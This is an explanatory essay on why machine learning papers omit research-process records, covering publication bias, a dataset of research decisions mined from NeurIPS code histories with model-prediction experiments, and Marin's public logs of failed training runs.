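# Missing records of how machine learning research is done, and what they mean for training AI researchers

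## What research-process data is and why papers leave it out

A machine learning paper describes a method and the experiments that support it. Research-process data is the record of how the researchers developed the method and chose the experiments: the options they considered, the runs that failed, the directions they abandoned and the reason for each choice. Several groups now train AI systems to do research, but those systems mostly have only papers to learn from.

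A hypothetical project shows how much papers leave out. Two researchers spend three months trying to improve a mixture-of-experts language model and then write a paper. In this kind of model, a component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

| Time | What happened | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | They list three ideas: a fixed hashing rule, a penalty that spreads text evenly over the experts, and a "linked" router that also receives the previous layer's choice. They drop hashing because a colleague once had trouble with it. They pick the linked router because it takes a day to code. | The linked router |
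| Weeks 2–4 | Nine runs diverge. The cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. | The final learning rate, in an appendix |
| Weeks 5–6 | The linked router beats the old one by 2%. They then tune the old router with equal care, and the lead shrinks to 0.3%. One of them wants to quit. The other notices that the lead is still 2% on computer code. | A 2% gain on code |
| Weeks 7–10 | They make the project about code. Two variants fail and one works. | The variant that works, after a page on why code needs consistent routing |
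| Weeks 11–12 | The computing budget runs out and they cancel a large run. | A line that leaves larger models to future work |

The paper reports six of the project's 41 training runs. Nothing in it is false, and a reader could rebuild the linked router from it. But it leaves out week 6, when the project nearly ended and the researchers made the decision that the result depended on.

### Four layers of record

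The missing material has four layers: code changes, run logs, options considered and reasons.

Code changes are the saved edits to a project's programs. Programmers keep them as a series of commits, each showing the date and the lines that changed. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recover research decisions from these histories. In one of their examples, one commit changes a router's code, another updates the training script, and a third plots the results. Together, the commits reflect a decision to study a new router as an alternative to the original. The method can recover only decisions that leave a trace in the repository. In the invented project, the hashing idea never became code, so no commit would show it.

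Run logs are the files that a training run writes as it goes, with its settings, its error at each step and its final scores. They would include all nine diverged runs but wouldn't explain why the runs diverged. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, a 2026 essay from an investment firm's publication, argues that a model will learn noise if it learns only that an experiment failed, and not whether the tools or the idea were at fault. The nine failures look like evidence against the linked router until somebody writes down that the learning rate caused them.

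The options considered are all the next steps the researchers thought about, including ideas they dismissed in a sentence. Air Street Press proposes that scientists record each option's cost, the result they expect from it and how confident they are in that result. They would do this before knowing the outcome, because hindsight makes the successful route look inevitable.

Reasons are the hardest layer to do without. Someone who saw only that the team cancelled its large run might conclude that large runs aren't worth the effort, when the team had run out of money. Reasons can also be bad ones. For example, something other than hashing may have caused the colleague's trouble with it.

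Software produces code changes and run logs as a by-product of the work, while options and reasons survive only if a person writes them down. *AI Researcher Hub*, an essay that an AI agent wrote and Shiro Takagi edited, explains why people rarely do. Nobody knows in advance which observation will later matter, so a useful record has to include nearly everything, and keeping it by hand takes about as much effort as the research. (For an AI agent, whose every action already passes through a computer, the cost is close to zero.)

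### Why papers omit most of it

In a BBC talk published as *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, even when its facts are right. In the standard format, scientists present their results as a stream of neutral observations and ask what they might mean only in the discussion. Medawar argued that every inquiry instead starts from an expectation, often little better than a guess, which determines which observations count as relevant, which methods the scientists choose and which experiments they do at all. Medawar therefore proposed putting the discussion first.

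Machine learning papers usually open with the idea and its motivation, but that idea is the one that survived, and the paper leaves out the expectations that guided the earlier weeks of work. Those expectations are a large part of what people mean by research judgment, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and when to stop. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they built *EXP-Bench*, a test for AI research agents based on 51 machine learning papers. The papers gave a polished narrative and often left out the intermediate steps, and the team had to piece together experimental details from the text, the supplements and large bodies of code.

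The format of papers explains why they tell a tidy story, but not why whole experiments go unreported. The standard reference on that problem is Rosenthal (1979), *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. If researchers test a hundred effects that do not exist, using the customary 5% threshold for significance, about five tests will look positive by chance. In the extreme case that Rosenthal describes, journals publish those five and the other 95 stay in file drawers at the lab. Rosenthal introduced a way to calculate how many such unseen null results would be enough to overturn a published conclusion.

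Later studies measured how often null results go unreported, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several of their findings. In one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which journals accept studies before the results exist. Lee treats this as a controlled test. The comparison is not fully controlled, because researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap.

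Machine learning also has a file-drawer problem, in which negative results go unpublished, and the best measurement of it comes from one narrow area. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones.

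They also found a natural experiment. One group of 76 papers claimed that their methods were faster or needed less computation than standard numerical methods, and 61 of them gave the comparison in the abstract. A second group of 60 used a technique that, by McGreivy and Hakim's reading, its users knew to be slower. Only 5 of those gave the comparison in the abstract, and only 7 gave it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting but don't call it proof. The evidence covers one subfield, but few other explanations come to mind.

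An AI system that learns from papers inherits their skew toward successful results. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that a literature short of failed experiments "under-teaches falsification", and measures the shortage as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, 92% are presented as successful and about 36% replicate, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan offers such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and none is for machine learning.

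Researchers mostly see the value of sharing their failures but still do not publish them, because they gain little from doing so. Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 2024 for *The state of null results*. It found that 98% saw some benefit in sharing null results, but only 30% of those who had produced any had submitted them to a journal, and 82% of all respondents thought journals were less likely to accept them. They may be too pessimistic. Among 2,119 people who had submitted a paper based on null results, 58% reported that the journal accepted their latest one and 37% that it did not. However, the survey has no acceptance rate for positive results to compare this with, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

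*Reproducibility* (2025) lists much the same deterrents for AI: rejection, the time a write-up takes from other work, and the lack of citations. McGreivy and Hakim add one specific to machine learning for science, where careers and well-paid jobs depend on the assumption that the tools are useful.

Publishing more negative results would not be enough to capture research-process data. A journal devoted to negative results in biomedicine ran from 2002 to 2017 and, by Air Street Press's count, published around 200 papers. Even those were finished studies with a negative conclusion. No journal would have published the nine diverged runs or the discarded hashing idea as a paper, so this kind of data has to come from outside the publication system.

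The remaining reason is company secrecy, which may be the largest for the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Work that exposed product weaknesses or revealed commercially valuable techniques became harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. A company that delays a finished paper has even less reason to release the failed runs behind it, since rivals could use them to avoid the same failures. Whatever process data such companies hold therefore stays in private logs.

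### Learning from demonstrations and learning from scores

Whether the missing records matter for training depends on how a machine could use them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways to train a machine with help from a human expert. Reinforcement learning uses the expert's scores of the machine's behavior, while imitation learning uses the expert's demonstrations of the task.

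Both methods train a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, meaning everything seen and done so far, and let $a_t$ be the action at that step. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training consists of changing them. Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It takes $n$ recorded trajectories of $T$ steps each and maximizes the log-probability of what the demonstrator did next:

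$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^{i} \mid h_t^{i}\right)$$

In week 6 of the invented project, the history contains a suspicious 2% lead and the action is to tune the old router. If the model gives this action a probability of 0.1, the action adds log 0.1, or about −2.3, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds about −0.7. These values are the same whether or not tuning the old router was a good idea.

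Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same objective as a loss to minimize, with the current state in place of the full history. They note that ordinary language model training is based on this objective. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on written research decisions is therefore behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues also stress that the demonstrator need not be optimal. The learner tries to do about as well as the demonstrator on a reward it never sees, and there are theoretical limits on how close it can get.

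Reinforcement learning needs that reward in the open. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as the largest expected sum of rewards, which in the same notation is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over trajectories that the policy produces. The model acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This way, a model can discover moves that no demonstrator made, but somebody has to supply $r$, and the model has to be able to try many times.

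### Why the score is weak in machine learning research

The rules of chess supply a reward, and automated tests supply a usable one for programming exercises. The rewards available for research are weak, meaning that they are slow, noisy, expensive or poor measures of what people want.

The invented project took three months to produce one paper, and its citations would take years to arrive. Checking even a single experiment can be slow. Kon and colleagues ran the code from only some of their agents' attempts because it took so long to run.

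Conference acceptance comes sooner than citations, but it is a noisy measure of quality. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of a conference track for refutations, lists some embarrassing decisions. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model from a large one. ICLR initially rejected Adam, a training algorithm that became a standard choice, then reversed its decision. NeurIPS also rejected one of ICLR's best papers of 2025 a year earlier, when it had essentially the same contributions. Famous mistakes can't show how often reviewers get it wrong, but the NeurIPS organizers took the problem seriously enough to run experiments on it in 2014 and 2021.

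If training instead rewarded a method for beating the existing one, a model could score well by learning to choose weak baselines. In McGreivy and Hakim's review, 60 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat an existing method had used a weak baseline, such as a standard solver run more accurately, and so more slowly, than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results against stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven.

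Some parts of the field have quick, reliable scores, such as the speed of a program or the error of a small model after a fixed amount of training. These scores help researchers improve an idea they have already chosen, but are much less useful for judging whether the idea was worth three months of work.

### The hope under test

A model might learn research judgment by imitation, without anyone grading each decision, if the records it learned from were good enough and included the options considered and the reasons for each choice. Gong and colleagues call the lack of supervision, meaning examples to learn from, a central bottleneck for AI systems that explore research questions. Lee compares this kind of learning to that of senior scientists, who get a feel for which directions are dead ends from years of failed attempts, most of them unpublished. Lee concedes that this is an analogy. A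 person who lived through the failures may have learned something that a written account doesn't convey.

Air Street Press proposes a test of whether models can learn research judgment from records of past decisions. One model would get only papers, another would get the papers plus decision histories, and both would rank the next experiments on unfamiliar projects. If the histories help only in the laboratory that produced them, they are useful as institutional memory, but if they also help elsewhere, judgment can be learned from a record.

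Whether models can learn research judgment from records matters to forecasters of AI progress because many of their scenarios depend on AI systems that do AI research. Choosing which experiments deserve computing time is a separate skill from writing the code and running them, and a system that chooses badly wastes much of the speed it gains elsewhere. If models can learn this judgment only by doing research and waiting for the results, slow experiments will hold back the development of such systems. If they can learn it from records, the timing depends more on who has enough good ones, and a company with years of internal logs could develop a capable AI researcher sooner than the pace of its experiments would suggest.

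## Research decisions recovered from the code histories of NeurIPS papers

ResearchTrails is a dataset of research decisions that Gong and colleagues extracted from the public code histories of papers from 2022 to 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Gong and colleagues use the changes that researchers saved in their code as a proxy for the decisions behind those changes, so researchers don't have to keep a separate record.

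### From commits to decisions

The pipeline first pairs each paper with its repository on GitHub, a website where researchers publish code. It keeps a repository only if the authors made at least five commits before publication and their work spans at least 30 days. A copied repository, or "fork", includes every commit from the original, so a team that built on someone else's code would seem to have made that person's decisions too. For forks, the pipeline counts only the commits made after the copying, unless the original's introductory file contains the paper's full title, in which case the original was probably the authors' own earlier repository.

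GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then reads the commits in order. It reads most of a code file's text when the file first appears, and only the changed lines after that. It classifies each commit as irrelevant to the research, supporting or revising an earlier decision, beginning a new one, or containing several decisions. It puts unclear changes on a list of open threads, which later commits may settle. It groups commits that carry out the same scientific choice into one decision, and also counts a sweep through many values of one setting as one decision.

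Each decision gets a category. "Method" covers changes to what the paper proposes, and "experiment" covers changes to its evaluation. "Ablation" usually means removing or varying one part of a method to see what it contributes, but here it also includes most changes to the method's settings, such as the learning rate.

Each decision also gets an outcome. It is "superseded" if a later decision clearly took over the same role, and "abandoned" if the authors dropped it without a clear successor. Every other decision is "retained", including any that the history never shows the authors dropping.

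The model receives the paper's title and abstract but is instructed not to infer decisions from them or invent motives or failed experiments. It must quote the exact lines of code behind every decision, and a program checks the quotations against the repository. This should catch fabricated evidence, but not misreadings of real evidence.

Most of what the model read was routine programming. It classified 57% of the 117,852 commits (counting each piece of a very large commit separately) as irrelevant to any research decision, and only 4% began a single new decision. Reading the repositories took about 1.2 billion tokens, the word pieces that language models process, and made up 99% of the model costs.

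One of the projects concerned "curvature tuning", a way to adjust a trained neural network by changing the shape of ReLU, a simple function that the network applies throughout. On September 6, 2024, the authors introduced a smooth replacement for ReLU. They replaced it with a second version four days later, and with a blend of two functions in late November. Along the way, they added one kind of noise to their training images, then another, and tried an older type of image network. The model's summary lists the noise experiments and the older network among the "unproductive explorations" that the authors gave up. The result is a recognizable, dated account of a research project, including false starts that authors rarely describe in a paper.

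### Why so few papers qualify

| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers, 2022–2025 | about 15,000 | 100% |
| With a matched repository | about 5,000 | 33% |
| With a usable history | 677 | 4.5% |
| In the dataset | 599 | 4% |

The steepest loss comes after the matching, when about 86% of the repositories drop out. The likely reason is that many authors develop their code privately and upload the finished version all at once, which leaves no history to mine. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) describes such one-time releases as very common in the field.

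Even a long history may omit the exploratory work. For *Variolite* (2017), Kery, Horvath and Myers interviewed ten researchers who program with data. Nine used version control, the software that stores commits, for other projects, but only three used it for exploratory work. In a follow-up survey of 60 data scientists, 48% did not use it for exploration. To keep old attempts, 79% of respondents often turned code into comments, which the computer skips, and many saved copies of a file under a new name. The survey is almost ten years old and covers data scientists in general, so the figure for NeurIPS authors today could be quite different. But the reason people gave, that version control was too much trouble for code they might throw away, probably still applies.

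Researchers also clean up their code before sharing it. Subramanian, Hamdan and Borchers, in *Casual Notebooks and Rigid Scripts*, studied 21 people who write code to analyze data and found that several removed "scratchpad" code before passing their work on. One participant's script had a comment that the data were not normally distributed, which explained the choice of statistical test, but the code that had checked the distribution was gone. Commit histories usually have the opposite gap, preserving a step without the reason for it.

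Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, lets users easily reorder, delete or merge commits. Bird, Rigby and colleagues warned in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009) that an official repository may therefore not reflect what actually happened. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025), Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues compared successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories and found altered histories in about 1.1% of them. Their method detects only changes to a history that was already public, so it misses any cleanup before release, when researchers have the most reason to do it.

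The 599 projects are therefore not a random sample. Their authors were willing to show months of unfinished work, or at least didn't bother to hide it. Companies with trade secrets are probably underrepresented. Every project also ended in a paper that NeurIPS accepted, so the dataset has no projects that came to nothing, which are the failures that waste the most work.

### How much failure the dataset contains

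ResearchTrails contains 13,271 decisions, or about 22 per project. Researchers abandoned 11.5% of them, roughly 1,530. That is between two and three abandoned decisions per project, which will seem low to most people who have done research.

The labeling is part of the explanation. Suppose the two researchers with the linked router had committed their code regularly. Their project was full of setbacks, but it would contribute only one or two abandoned decisions. The hashing rule, which they never coded, would be missing from the history. Their nine diverged runs would probably appear as one change to the learning rate, labeled "retained" because the final value stayed in the code. The large run they cancelled might also count as retained, if its settings file was still in the repository at the end. Of the two variants that failed in weeks 7 to 10, one might count as abandoned and the other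 as superseded by the variant that worked.

Some failures are also labelled "superseded". Authors usually replace a component because they are unhappy with it, but the 11.5% excludes those decisions. When the model is unsure whether a later decision is a true replacement, it must choose "abandoned". This instruction moves some decisions from "superseded" to "abandoned", but it doesn't affect failed experiments whose code is still there.

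A better estimate of how often research steps fail would need a record of every step. AI agents can produce one because software can save their steps automatically. *Scientist World* (2026) stores every agent's attempt as a repository with its complete development history.

ResearchTrails also lacks results, so it shows what researchers did but not what they saw beforehand. The pipeline records the names and sizes of logs, saved models and output files but withholds their contents from the labeling model. It also strips the outputs from notebooks, where many researchers mix code with results. Git would be an imperfect source of results anyway. *Probing the Design Space* (2025) notes that version control for code often leaves it unclear which version of a program produced which experiment, or even which experiments there were.

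This matters for imitation. In the behavior cloning objective, the history $h_t$ is supposed to hold everything seen and done so far. In ResearchTrails it is

$$h_t = (p, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is a fixed instruction and the rest are earlier decisions. The researchers with the linked router tuned the old router in week 6 because a 2% lead looked suspicious. A model trained on their trail would see that they introduced a new router, compared it with the old one and then tuned the old one. It could learn that people often tune the old method at about this point. It could not learn to be suspicious of a lead, because the lead isn't in the record.

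### Predicting the next decision

Gong and colleagues tested whether these trails help a model predict what researchers do next. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the first one, two or three decisions of a project and had it predict the next. They chose such short histories because the next step is hardest to predict early on. Predictions stopped improving once the model was given about three to five earlier decisions.

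A language model scored each prediction against the real decision. It gave 0 to 2 points for matching the part of the project acted on, such as the optimizer or the evaluation data, and 0 to 2 for matching the kind of action, such as replacing, extending or comparing, for a total of 0 to 4. It also scored the specific choice, such as which dataset to add, but the total excludes that score.

Nineteen projects supplied the training material and 134 others served as the test. In the main method, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, used the 19 trails to write "skills", a file of advice that goes into the predictor's prompt. For comparison, it also wrote one file from the final papers alone and another from the same trails with the decisions in random order. Other versions of the predictor got no help or were given whole trails as examples, either all 19, two random ones, or the two most relevant.

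The table gives the average scores with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and the spread over three runs. The last column gives the overall average with Opus 5 as the judge.

| Help given to the predictor | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average | Average, Opus 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 ± 0.09 | 1.29 ± 0.02 | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| All 19 trails | 1.33 ± 0.10 | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
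| Two random trails | 1.24 ± 0.04 | 1.22 ± 0.02 | 1.27 ± 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| Two most relevant trails | 1.36 ± 0.04 | 1.46 ± 0.02 | 1.50 ± 0.08 | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Skills from shuffled trails | 1.36 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.18 | 1.39 ± 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Skills from final papers | 1.50 ± 0.02 | 1.23 ± 0.06 | 1.27 ± 0.03 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Skills from trails | 1.70 ± 0.09 | 1.56 ± 0.09 | 1.61 ± 0.01 | 1.62 | 1.83 |

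Skills from the trails came first at every length and under both judges. They raised the average by 0.29 compared with no help, while skills from the papers barely raised it. This is the best evidence in the study that code histories contain something papers lack.

The average hides how the effect of the paper-based skills changed over a project. After one decision, they produced a gain of 0.24 points, more than half of the trails' 0.44, but after two or three decisions they were worse than no help at all. Plausibly, this is because papers are a fair guide to how a project starts, with a method and then a test of it, but not to the weeks of revision that follow.

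The shuffled trails are a clever control because they contain the same decisions in the same format. If the skills helped only by teaching the predictor how ResearchTrails phrases a decision, shuffling should have done little harm, but it removed 0.27 of the 0.29-point gain. The effect was not uniform. After two decisions, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.15 points with Opus 5 as the judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it lowered the score by 0.25 at the same length, but the shuffled score varied so much between runs that its range overlaps with the unshuffled one. Order clearly matters overall, but the size of the effect is uncertain, particularly because the spreads don't measure how the results would change with a different set of 19 projects.

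### What the skills teach

The skills file shows what kind of knowledge raised the score. Under its rules, the predictor first checks whether the project already has a mechanism, data and a way to measure results, and then predicts whatever is missing. If there is data but no measurement, the next decision will probably be to define one. If there is a mechanism and a measurement but no ablation, the next decision will probably be to vary the newest setting. When no rule applies, the predictor should guess a small extension or replacement of whatever the researchers worked on last, which the file describes as the most common behavior at all three lengths.

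This is sound knowledge, mostly of how machine learning projects go on average, and a new graduate student could use some of it. The file includes instructions not to commit to specific values or models, not to forecast whether a decision will last, and not to propose an unrelated new direction or a comparison with outside work unless one has already come up in the project. These instructions help the predictor score well under this system, but some are bad advice for a researcher, since projects often need an outside comparison. The researchers with the linked router saved their paper when one of them noticed something unusual in the results, and a predictor that follows this file would rarely suggest anything unusual.

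Gong and colleagues also gave the skills to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for research advice. In the two examples they show, the advice changed from trying a fix to first finding out which component was at fault. The advice improved both times, and this comes closer to showing research judgment than any of the scores do, but two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens.

### Training a small model on the trails

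The other experiment trained the model itself. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The small training set had 375 examples, made by cutting off each of 125 trails after one, two and three decisions.

In the first stage, the model learned by behavior cloning to predict the recorded next decision. To follow its progress on unseen projects, Gong and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For a decision of $S$ tokens, it is

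$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log \pi_\theta(a_{t,s}\mid h_t, a_{t,<s})\right)$$

where $a_{t,s}$ is the decision's token number $s$ and $a_{t,<s}$ stands for the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Perplexity fell throughout the five passes over the data, so by this measure the model kept getting better at imitation. But the judge's score for the model's own predictions rose from 1.03 to 1.20 by the third pass and then stopped improving. The two measures can diverge partly because perplexity depends on every token of the recorded wording, while the judge's score depends only on the part of the project and the type of action.

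The second stage was reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. For each history, the model wrote eight candidate decisions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them. The training then compared each candidate's reward $R_k$ with the average of its group:

$$\hat{A}_k = R_k - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

If the eight candidates score 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5. The best candidate gets +2.5, its difference from the average, and becomes more likely, while the worst gets −1.5 and becomes less likely. When all eight tie, every difference is zero, so training skips the group. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

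This raised the score given by GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge that supplied the reward, from 1.20 to 1.51. The score given by Opus 5 also rose, from 1.33 to 1.64, which suggests the model didn't just learn GPT-5.6 Sol's quirks. Between the seventh and tenth passes, Opus 5's score fell from 1.67 to 1.64 while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed. That could be early overfitting to the reward, or noise.

The training experiment is weaker evidence than the skills experiment because it has no comparison model trained on shuffled trails or on papers. Some of the improvement may come from learning how ResearchTrails phrases decisions and how large a step it counts as one decision. The experiment does show that 375 examples are enough to raise the score, which is encouraging given how few usable histories there are.

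### What the score measures

A score of 1.62 out of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing that the scoring guide gives 2 points for a prediction that gets only the action or only its target right. If the researchers replaced the optimizer, a prediction that they would replace the tokenizer earns 2 points for the action. If they increased the batch size, a prediction that they would decrease it earns 2 points for the target. A model can therefore earn points by predicting the most common type of action, regardless of the project.

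The score also does not measure whether the model predicted the specific choice. If the researchers set the batch size to 32 and the model predicts 128, the prediction gets all 4 points. Gong and colleagues defend this by arguing that such choices are strategically the same, and often they are. But for the researchers with the linked router, one learning rate made nine runs diverge and another made the method work, and predicting either one would get the same score.

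Both judges are consistent. When they scored the same 100 predictions repeatedly, their average scores barely changed, and each judge's agreement with itself on the total score was about 0.7 (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). To test the judges' accuracy, Opus 5 wrote artificial predictions with known target scores. Both judges gave exact copies and paraphrases a perfect 4 and unrelated decisions close to 0. Near misses, which should have scored 2, got 2.39 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.68 from Opus 5. These errors are larger than the gain from the skills. The comparison still holds if the judges overscore every method equally, but a method that produces more near misses would get an undeserved advantage.

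No people took part in these checks. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the decisions, Opus 5 wrote the skills and test cases, and both judged the predictions. Agreement between two such models is weak evidence that a person would agree. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two language models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, compare pairs of research ideas. The models gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but each matched human verdicts only 64–65% of the time. However, two humans matched each other only 44% of the time, and most disagreements between models and humans involved ties. Deciding whether two decisions are similar should also be easier than deciding which idea is better.

 

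Gong and colleagues report no human check of the labels either, although every later result depends on them. They could have asked some of the papers' authors whether the trails match what they remember. One published example, a method for speeding up transformers (the networks behind language models) by merging similar tokens, looks doubtful. In the trail, the first decision is dated October 2022 and the second January 2024. The first was to run an older method's published code, so that method's authors may well have made those early commits.

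A deeper problem is that a recorded change may make no difference, as the same code history shows. In March 2024 the authors replaced the average similarity they used to score tokens in text models with the sum plus the average. For a fixed number of tokens, this multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking that the method uses to merge tokens. The authors replaced the new formula a month later. A model that predicted the March change would have earned full marks even though the change didn't affect the ranking.

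The reward depends only on how closely the model matches what the authors did next, so matching an abandoned decision earns as much as matching a retained one. ResearchTrails has outcome labels that could separate the two, but they would be a crude guide to quality, since "retained" is the default. Acting like a typical NeurIPS author might still be a big improvement for a weak research agent. Testing this would require running the experiments the model proposes and comparing the results, which is the slow, expensive feedback that imitation was supposed to avoid.

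## Marin and other open projects that publish their failed runs

Marin, an open lab for training language models, publishes much of what the commit histories in ResearchTrails leave out: the results of each run, the runs that failed and often the reason for a change. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and in 2025 it joined Open Athena, a nonprofit. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes the aim as making the whole process of developing a model public, including the code, data, experiments and training logs.

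### How Marin records an experiment

Each Marin experiment begins as a GitHub issue, a numbered discussion page attached to the project's code, where a researcher states the goal and usually a hypothesis. The researcher then writes the experiment as code, and a colleague reviews it before the run starts. Marin's introductory file describes this code as a set of steps that depend on one another, such as splitting a dataset into tokens and then training a model on it. During training, the measurements appear live on Weights & Biases, a website for tracking experiments. Afterwards, someone writes up what happened and closes the issue with a conclusion.

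The hypothesis is therefore public before the result, which is close to what Air Street Press proposed. For its largest runs, the team also publishes a forecast of the final loss (the model's prediction error). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that two earlier large runs finished within 1% of their forecasts.

### A cooldown that went wrong

In early 2025, Marin was training its first major model, which had about eight billion parameters. Training usually ends with a "cooldown", in which the learning rate falls. After its first cooldown, the model responded poorly to supervised fine-tuning. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, the team guessed at the time that the cooldown had stopped too early. Its final learning rate, 0.00017, was closer to the highest rate used for OLMo 2, a comparable open model, than to OLMo 2's final rate.

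Under issue 898, the team lowered the learning rate a further tenfold over about 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning did improve, but the training loss began to rise slowly. The team didn't understand why, though they would have understood a sudden failure. They reset the optimizer, the part of the program that turns errors into changes to the model, and removed weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, but neither change helped.

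In issue 916, the team tested a new hypothesis, that the loss gets worse when the learning rate falls below a certain floor. The team names its runs after animals, and called these *Spoonbill*. The plan, described in a report begun on March 31, 2025, *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, was to repeat the cooldown but stop lowering the learning rate at 0.00003, just above where the loss had started to rise, and to mix in a little fine-tuning data. The loss still rose, at about the same point or slightly earlier. The team then started another run that recorded more of what was happening inside the model.

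Those measurements showed that the fault was in the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. The layer's parameters were growing out of control. According to *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss rose only some time after this layer's gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters, had exploded. That helps explain why the loss curve alone had been such a poor guide to the problem.

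The cure was a penalty called z-loss. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the model turns scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{z_v}$ by their sum, $Z = \sum_v e^{z_v}$. When the correct token is $y$, the loss with the penalty is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{Z} + \lambda\,(\log Z)^2$$

and the team set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the first term does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting together. The second term does. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, $\log Z$ is about 2.4 and the penalty is about 0.0006. After adding 100 to each score, $\log Z$ is about 102.4 and the penalty is about 1.05.

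The loss did not rise in a quick test, and a new version of the Spoonbill run confirmed the fix. The team then used z-loss in the model's final cooldown, which covered 1.34 trillion tokens.

Marin's record also explains that the team left z-loss out at first because training was stable without it and they wanted to keep things simple. A separate test, Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B*, compared two pairs of smaller models and found that the penalty made no discernible difference to their loss or test scores. Combined with the failed cooldown, this result means that z-loss adds protection with little downside, though alone it would look like a reason to leave z-loss out. The team made z-loss its default. More than a year later, Dial found that a newer design also failed without it in long training runs.

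Because Marin publishes results as well as decisions, a history built from its record could take the form

$$h_t = (g, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $g$ is the goal stated in the issue, each $a$ is a decision and each $o$ is what the researchers saw afterwards. A model trained on the Spoonbill runs would see the loss rise a second time before it had to predict the decision to measure the model's internals.

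### Which layers survive

Code changes and run logs are the best-preserved records, but they are incomplete. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")*, which covers the cooldown before these problems, is missing some charts because they come from a private project.

These projects record the reasons for their decisions unusually often, including some embarrassing ones. In the summer of 2025, Marin's next model, with 32 billion parameters, had repeated spikes in its loss. The team limited the size of each update and skipped suspicious ones, which at best made the spikes smaller. After about 80,000 steps, the loss jumped and didn't return to its old level. The team rebuilt the optimizer's records of past updates, then tried a different optimizer called Muon, but neither worked. Finally, without restarting the model from scratch, they added QK-Norm, which keeps certain values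 in the attention mechanism at a steady scale, and the spikes disappeared.

QK-Norm was already a well-known remedy for spikes, but Marin's report on the ones in its run says the team had been "too proud, too foolish" to use it because several earlier models had trained smoothly without it. This is useful to a learner because it shows how success at one scale made the researchers overconfident at another.

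Marin's retrospective on the 32-billion-parameter run explains that the team hadn't had time to tune Muon properly, and in 2026 the lab used a variant of Muon to train a far larger model. A model trained on only the outcome of the first attempt might learn that Muon is a poor choice for large models.

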